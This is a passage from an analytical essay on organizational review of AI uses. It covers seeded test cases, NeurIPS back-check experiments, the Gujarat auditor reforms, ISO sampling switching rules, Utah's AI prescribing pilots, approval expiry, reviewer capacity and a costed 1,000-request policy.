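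Hit rates on projected images also overstate screeners' performance, since screeners caught more of the projected images than of the real items. One reason may be that some projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. About a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when objects were projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than when they were projected into bags (8%). An organization that seeds its risk reviews with invented requests should likewise treat the hit rate as an upper estimate, because those requests may have a suspiciously tidy flaw or come from a team nobody has heard of.

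Getting enough tests is a bigger obstacle. Buser and colleagues found that separating stronger from weaker screeners with the minimum reliability usually recommended took roughly 100 test images per screener, and about twice as many if the score was to have consequences for the individual. A screener gets through that many in a few months. If an office received 1,000 AI requests a year and 3% were seeded tests, the whole office would see only 30. If it caught 24 of them, its true hit rate could be from about 61% to 92%. Thirty tests are enough to detect a collapse in attention, but not to rank reviewers or notice a small decline.

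Scores can also rise without any improvement in skill. At the airport, the average hit rate climbed towards 90% over the four years. Training and experience may explain this, but screeners had also seen many of the same images repeatedly, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Because nearly everyone scored well, the test became worse at distinguishing between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the images that screeners almost always catch, but a manager who wants a good score would keep them. Reviewers can also warn each other when a test is circulating.

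Seeding may improve attention as well as measure it, because it makes problems less rare. The airport data can't show this, since every screener saw the test images. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a separate experiment in which newly trained airport screeners detected more banned objects during a batch when such objects were common. The improvement lasted into the next batch, when the objects were rare again.

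In the laboratory study *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Scattering 50 test displays with feedback among 250 ordinary ones helped them find more of the real targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But when students had to look for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Similarly, reviewers tested repeatedly with seeded privacy flaws might get better at spotting privacy flaws but not discrimination.

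The other limit is that seeded cases take up reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether one person who also sees many seeded images does better than two people who check every image independently, for the same total workload. Volunteers in the seeded version found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and it wasn't clear that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. The study involved only a few dozen volunteers looking at artificial images, so its results may not hold for professionals. Still, it suggests that an organization shouldn't drop second reviews just because it has started seeding test cases.

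Covert tests like those at the airport, or the fake study that US investigators sent to three IRBs, cover more of the process than a flawed request added to one reviewer's queue. A request submitted through the normal intake form also tests whether the form sends it to the right tier. Buser and colleagues give another reason to keep such tests secret. A screener who learns that a bag contained no projected image may assume that the bag is safe, and an officer who knows how the organization marks its test cases could likewise assume that unmarked requests are safe.

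### Back-checks and the NeurIPS experiments

Seeded cases cover only problems that somebody thought to invent. In a back-check, a second reviewer repeats a sample of real reviews without seeing the first results, which measures how consistent reviewers are. If the two reviewers often disagree, the outcome depends heavily on who does the review.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run the best-known experiments of this kind. In 2014 and again in 2021, it sent about 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees. In 2021 it didn't tell the committees that a paper had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

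| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021, the committees agreed on 77% of papers, compared with the 65% agreement that random decisions would have produced. Chance agreement is that high because most papers get rejected. The last row is more informative because it shows that about half of the accepted papers got in partly because of which committee reviewed them.

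This distortion would be much worse in a fast lane, where nearly everything passes. Two reviewers who each object to a random 2% of requests will agree 96% of the time. At NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. The committees still agreed on about 96% of the papers. A back-check should therefore report how often reviewers object to the same requests, which here was 3 of the 42 papers that either committee flagged.

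When reviewers disagree, it doesn't always mean that one of them made a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had differed, and 48% of the answers described a borderline paper that could have been accepted or rejected. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who organized the 2014 experiment, trace about half of the variation in reviewers' recommendations to subjective opinion. Judging whether a paper is interesting is probably more subjective than judging whether a tool exposes medical records, but the ethics flags suggest that risk judgments can be inconsistent too.

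Comparing the two NeurIPS experiments offers some evidence on whether review gets worse as volume grows. Submissions grew more than fivefold between them, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. The experiments showed no sign of this, although the 2014 sample was small. NeurIPS had recruited far more reviewers as it grew, so the result doesn't show what happens when a fixed team gets five times the work. The second experiment added about 10% to the reviewing workload, which gives an idea of how much work a thorough back-check takes.

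A back-check can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both reviewers missed. Suppose two officers independently read all 140 files in full review. One identifies 40 risky uses and the other 36, and 32 are on both lists. The second officer therefore found 80% of the first officer's 40. If the second officer also found 80% of all the risky uses, there are about 45 in total (36 ÷ 0.8). Together the officers found 44, which leaves about one that both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both officers tend to miss the same problems. For example, if neither ever opens the shared drive, neither will find the letters.

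Reviewers can easily reach a high level of agreement without reviewing carefully. Two reviewers who approve every request will always agree. A second reviewer who can see the first decision may copy it, and a team under pressure to look consistent can settle on the more lenient answer. Including some files from two or three years ago, with the original decisions hidden, would help expose a shared shift in standards. If today's reviewers approve requests that their predecessors refused on the same evidence, someone should ask what justified the change.

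### Indicators worth publishing

An organization could publish five figures a year that say more about its reviews than turnaround time does.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-case rate | Estimated risky uses in the fast lane, divided by all risky uses | A narrow definition of "risky" lowers it |
| Reversal rate after audit | Share of randomly audited approvals that auditors would refuse or change | Lenient auditors lower it |
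| Seeded flaws caught | Share of flawed test cases stopped, next to the share of sound ones stopped | Easy or familiar tests raise it |
| Overlap in objections | Requests both reviewers object to, divided by requests either objects to | A shared blind spot doesn't show |
| Reviews that changed the product | Share of full reviews after which someone confirmed a change in the product itself | Trivial changes raise it |

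Each figure needs its sample size and a range. In the audit that found two risky uses among 387 files, the missed-case rate is about 9% but could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%, so a fall to 7% the next year would be little evidence of a real change.

The missed-case rate and the reversal rate can change independently. For example, auditors may reverse an approval because the team skipped a required test, even if the use qualified for fast-track approval. The reversal rate is also meaningful only if auditors choose approvals at random. If they look only at cases that drew complaints, the rate mostly reflects who complains.

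The share of reviews that changed the product is the easiest measure to inflate, since wording changes can count towards it, as ethics boards' edits to consent forms suggest. If a review required a search assistant to exclude personnel folders from its index, for example, an auditor should check that the folders are excluded and count that change separately from a reworded description. A falling share can be good news if teams have learned to fix problems before they apply. It is more worrying if reviewers are also catching a smaller share of the flaws planted to test them.

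None of these figures has an agreed pass mark. Levy and Perl note that the main AI risk frameworks don't define acceptable risk in numbers, whereas aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. An organization therefore has to choose its own limit, preferably before the audit. One limit won't suit every use, so the organization should publish the missed-case rate separately for uses that affect people's rights or safety.

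## Rules that keep review meaningful as volume grows

If managers decide case by case how to respond when they find that reviewers are missing more problems, the deadlines that weakened the review can also delay the repair, as they did when NASA kept waiving its launch constraint. Rules written in advance make the response harder to put off. The evidence is much stronger for some rules than for others, and all of them require money, reviewers' time or applicants' patience.

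### Reviewers who don't depend on the applicant

Reviewers have a reason to be lenient if the applicant chooses them, pays them or can decline to use them again. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, India, run with the state's pollution regulator.

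Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

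The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest got four changes together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

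Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reforms cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

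Emissions at the reformed plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. This is stronger evidence than most studies of review offer, because it shows a change in emissions, which the review was meant to control. The reduction probably depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its electricity or water supply as a penalty.

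The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together. Back-checks alone give weak incentives if a lenient auditor still gets rehired, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. They also found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, though it came from outside the randomized comparison.

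An organization could copy most of this for AI review. Software could assign reviewers at random from those qualified, and a central budget could pay for their time. A colleague from another office could repeat one review in five. Paying for accuracy would be riskier, because no instrument measures the privacy risk of a document-search assistant. Reviewers would earn the bonus by agreeing with the colleague who repeats their work, so they might learn to guess that colleague's answer.

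Independence also costs money. The fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the market price, not counting the back-checks. Random assignment has another drawback in AI review, because a reviewer who already knows a team's systems may find problems that a newcomer would miss.

### Inspection that tightens after failures

Factories that buy parts in bulk have long varied how closely they inspect each supplier. In acceptance sampling, the buyer tests a random sample from each delivery and rejects the whole delivery if the sample contains too many defects. The international standard ISO 2859-1, which grew out of US military tables, specifies when the buyer must inspect more strictly and when it may inspect less strictly.

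| Current inspection | Changes to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two lots fail within five in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened | Acceptance stops | Five lots in total fail under tightened inspection |
| Normal | Reduced | A long run of good lots, steady production and consent from the responsible authority |
| Reduced | Normal | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular |

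With an excellent supplier, the buyer may go further and use skip-lot inspection, which tests only some lots, such as one in four. If a lot fails, the buyer goes back to inspecting every lot.

These rules make it much easier to restore inspection than to relax it. Relaxing it requires a long good record and someone's consent, while a single failure under reduced inspection automatically restores the normal level. Only a lot's first submission counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting a rejected lot. A similar rule for AI review would stop teams from erasing a refusal by rewording the form and submitting it again.

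Suppose a buyer accepts a defect rate of about 1% and receives parts in lots of 2,000. Normal inspection tests 125 parts from each lot and allows three defects, while tightened inspection tests the same number and allows two. A supplier whose true defect rate is 1% has only about a 1% chance of triggering tightened inspection in any five lots. If the defect rate rises to 4%, that chance is about 98%.

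An AI fast lane provides much less data. In the organization with 1,000 requests a year, auditors who check 126 fast-lane approvals, with extra weight on suspicious ones, would find about two misrated uses a year. Suppose a month "fails" if the auditors find at least one, and two failed months in five trigger tighter review. The chance of triggering in a given five months is about 18% if the fast lane contains 5 misrated uses and about 68% if it contains 15. The rule is therefore more likely to trigger when review has deteriorated than when it hasn't, but it causes some false alarms and can miss a threefold increase in misrated uses for months.

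AI uses also vary more than factory parts. Experience with ten harmless search assistants is little help in judging a request for a tool that screens job applicants. An organization would need a separate record for each kind of use, and each record would cover even fewer cases, so switching rules work best for requests that are common and similar.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah uses a staged version of this idea for AI in medicine. A state office can temporarily relax a rule for one company and one described use. In October 2026, it let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for mild acne, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400,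 and then checks a weekly sample.

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% under the 3/n rule. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit would be 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a physician could correct them, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a drug that could kill one patient in 500.

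It is harder to say what would bring back the stricter stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before it moves to lighter monitoring. Missing a benchmark "stops the advance", which keeps review at its current level. The state can also end an agreement at any time, which shuts the pilot down. Acceptance sampling has a step in between, which here would mean restoring physician approval for every prescription until the AI qualified again for lighter monitoring.

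To see why that step matters, suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks ten of them. A software update then raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The physician has a 40% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. Over those four weeks, about 40 patients will have received the wrong treatment. A rule that restored prior approval after the physician found one error would usually stop this within a month, but even at the original 1% error rate, it would trigger in about a third of four-week periods. Pharmacists' reports and patients' complaints could reveal the problem sooner.

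Such a rule would fit naturally in the safety protocol in Schedule B of Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The contract runs for 12 months and covers only the services that the protocol describes. All parties, including the state agency that licenses doctors, must sign any change to the protocol. This makes it hard for the company to widen the AI's role unnoticed, but it would also make an amendment a slow way to tighten review after a bad week.

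An earlier Utah pilot shows why it matters which cases count toward a track record. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician reviews every renewal. Originally, the AI could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah's pilots cover up to about 200 drugs each, so the 250 could include only one or two prescriptions for some drugs. The state changed the rule to require 250 in each group of medications, and the state office must still approve the move. In the second phase, the company checks 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

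In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staged design itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true of any scheme that relaxes review, including the sampling that factories use. The objection is strongest where the results of an occasional review can't trigger a return to continuous review.

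Utah's pilots also raise the problem of independence seen in Gujarat. In the renewal pilots, each company employs the physician whose name goes on the prescriptions. If that physician also judges whether the AI is good enough to advance, the company is paying for its own audit. The state says it verifies the key figures, and Nolla's contract lets the company share de-identified patient data with state-vetted outside auditors. The state also says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a human, but that is hard to achieve while the company pays for the physician's time.

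### Approvals that expire

Even a good first review can't protect against later changes. The organization can set triggers for a new review and also make every approval expire after a fixed period. Software can detect some triggers even if the team doesn't report them.

| Change | Example for the document-search assistant | Possible automatic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the language model | A new version number |
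| Data | Someone adds the personnel folders to the index | A folder missing from the approved list |
| Users | Caseworkers get access to a tool approved for the press office | New groups in the access records |
| Autonomy | The assistant starts to send replies it used to draft | Permission to send email |

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* offers a five-level scale for defining a change in autonomy, from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch. An assistant that moves up a level would need a new review, even if its software and data stayed the same. The framework automatically assigns the highest risk tier to systems at the top level.

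The framework also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including data sensitivity and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. This rule prevents a team from offsetting access to medical records with good scores elsewhere, but it could quickly fill the queue for full review. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of agents would land in the highest tier. In practice, high scores tend to occur together in the same agents, so the share would be lower. The framework illustrates its method with an example but gives no evidence that its triggers prevent harm.

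Expiry is useful for changes that leave no trace in the software, such as caseworkers gradually ceasing to check the assistant's answers. When an approval expires, the assistant stops until someone renews it, whereas it would keep running if a scheduled review slipped. Utah uses expiry in its pilots, which last at most 12 months unless the state decides to extend them. It can do so up to twice, for 12 months each time.

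There is little evidence that yearly renewal protects people in low-risk cases. When the revised Common Rule ended it for many low-risk studies, serious harms at Veterans Affairs showed no clear trend, though AI assistants change more than research studies do. An office with hundreds of renewals each year may also approve them in batches rather than review each one, and an employee may lose a useful tool because its owner was on leave when the renewal was due. Asking the owner only to confirm who uses the assistant and what they do with its answers is probably better than repeating the whole form.

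### Matching volume to reviewers

When requests grow faster than staff, a capacity rule makes applicants wait, so reviewers don't have to rush and managers don't have to narrow the intake form.

The organization needs some spare reviewer capacity because waits grow sharply as reviewers approach full use. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. If reviews average nine hours and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 36 working hours, or about a week. It rises to more than four weeks at 95% and 22 weeks at 99%. A manager who tries to keep every reviewer fully occupied will create the delays that drive teams to avoid review.

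One version of the rule limits launches to the number of full reviews the office can complete. If it can complete 12 a month, only 12 uses that need full review can launch that month, and teams compete for places. The other version caps the number of fast-lane approvals between audits, as RADAR does with its daily limits on each automated task. This cap limits the damage if the intake form has an undiscovered fault. It saves little staff time, since each approval takes only minutes.

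The evidence for capacity limits is indirect. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit, but their overall caseload made no difference. Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, but false reports were still common. Extra time helps only if reviewers also have a reason to use it well.

Capacity limits can leave a harmless tool waiting for weeks behind a risky one, and senior managers will ask for exceptions. The organization can grant some, as long as it publishes the number and counts the uses that skipped the queue as unreviewed.

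### What monitoring can replace

Monitoring after release can replace some review of faults that can be detected and reversed quickly, such as a search assistant's wrong answers. For irreversible harm, such as the disclosure of the medical-leave letters, monitoring can only limit how many people are affected, so someone still has to check the folders before launch.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) makes the strongest claims for monitoring. It analyzes 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database. Organizations found only 24 of them through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The paper found evidence of at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirements in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

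This comparison is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance with the monitoring duty partly by how the organization had detected the incident, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. They also searched incident reports automatically for keywords, so a company that monitored its system but didn't mention it publicly could look as if it hadn't. A "non-compliant" rating doesn't mean that a company broke the law, since the sample starts four years before the EU adopted the Act.

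Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that organizations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably leaves out many faults that organizations found and fixed themselves. Because of these missing faults, the 5% figure is very weak evidence of how well monitoring works. Suppose monitoring caught 900 of 1,000 faults, and that five of those 900 and 95 of the other 100 became public. The database would then contain 100 incidents, 5% of them detected internally, even though monitoring had caught 90% of all faults.

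The study gives a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. In hundreds of publicly known cases, outsiders noticed the harm first. In 57.5% of incidents, someone recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, but usually after the harm was done and in response to outside pressure. An organization that wants to replace some review with monitoring should first test whether its monitoring works, for example by planting a harmless fake record and timing how long it takes someone to report that the assistant has revealed it.

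Monitoring also takes staff time after launch, when the team may have moved to another project. And it can add to the privacy risk, because reviewers who read employees' questions to the assistant may learn things the employees wanted to keep private.

### A policy for 1,000 requests a year

The organization in the running example sends 140 of its 1,000 yearly requests to full review and fast-tracks 860. Suppose a full review takes nine hours and a fast-lane check takes fifteen minutes. The organization could adopt these rules:

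- Software assigns full reviews at random among qualified staff, whom a central office pays and appraises.
- A use that could cause serious, irreversible harm can't enter the fast lane.
- A fast-lane approval lasts 12 months and ends sooner if the model, data, users or autonomy change.
- Auditors give about ten fast-lane approvals a month the full review they skipped.
- If auditors find a misrated use in two months out of five, the office switches to a broader intake question that sends more cases to full review. It switches back after five clean months. If five months in total fail under the broader question, it closes the fast lane for the kinds of use involved until someone has fixed the form.
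- If the wait for full review exceeds four weeks, the office takes fewer new requests and leaves the checks in place.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 140 × 9 | 1,260 |
| Fast-lane checks | 860 × 0.25 | 215 |
| **Basic process** | | **1,475** |
| Audits of fast-lane approvals | 126 × 9 | 1,134 |
| Repeats of one full review in five | 28 × 9 | 252 |
| Seeded test cases, to write and review | 30 × 5 | 150 |
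| Yearly renewals | 600 × 0.25 | 150 |
| Reported changes, of which 20 need full review | 100 × 0.25 + 20 × 9 | 205 |
| **Total with added rules** | | **3,366** |

The added rules more than double the work. At 1,500 hours per person, the basic process needs about one full-time reviewer, while the full policy needs 2.2, or nearly three with enough slack to keep the queue short. Even so, the fast lane saves more than 60% of the 9,000 hours it would take to give all 1,000 requests a full review. The share saved rises with volume because the audit sample hardly grows.

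The tighter setting needs its own staffing plan. The broader question would send about 80 more cases to full review over five months, which would take roughly 700 extra hours. Three reviewers would then need about 2,100 hours but have only 1,875. The organization should decide in advance whether to borrow reviewers or accept fewer requests, because otherwise managers will have a strong reason to cancel the switch just when the audit has found a problem.

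Audits are a slow way to remove risky uses. They would find about two of the five misrated at intake, taking more than 500 hours for each one found. If renewals and reported changes revealed half of the 17 uses that became risky after approval in the earlier example, they would find eight or nine in 355 hours, or about 40 hours each. The one-half is a guess, and it depends on owners answering honestly. But an organization that cut the audits to save time would no longer know how often its form was wrong, so it could not apply the switching rule.

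### Teams that avoid the process

The most serious objection to stricter rules is that teams will stop asking for approval. On the assumptions above, the policy finds about 11 risky uses a year that the basic process would miss. That gain would disappear if the new rules led 12 of the 50 teams with risky requests to hide their plans, because the basic process would have sent 90% of their requests, or about 11, to full review. Teams with risky requests have the most to gain by hiding, because they face the longest reviews.

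Executives already report in surveys that employees use unapproved tools and that their companies bypass review for urgent launches, but the surveys can't show how much stricter rules would increase either practice. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat reassuring, because plants that faced random auditors and back-checks were about as likely to submit an audit as other plants. The rates were 70% and 74%, respectively, in the first year and 70% and 64% in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the central fund paid for the stricter audits, and Gujarat could close a plant for failing to submit an audit. An employee who pastes files into a personal AI account takes a much smaller risk.

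The organization can reduce the temptation by having its own staff do most of the extra work. About four fifths of the hours the policy adds go to audits, repeated reviews and test cases, none of which delay an applicant. Teams would notice the renewals, the new reviews after changes and any wait for full review. They care more about getting a prompt decision on ordinary requests than about how many files an auditor reads later.

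The organization should also look for unregistered AI uses, because an audit of approved requests cannot find them. It can compare the register with software invoices, browser records and the list of services that employees' accounts connect to, and it can let teams register existing tools without punishment. If most unregistered tools are harmless, the fast lane is probably too slow or too little known. If many are risky, teams are more likely avoiding full review, and the organization should shorten the wait for it before weakening any checks.
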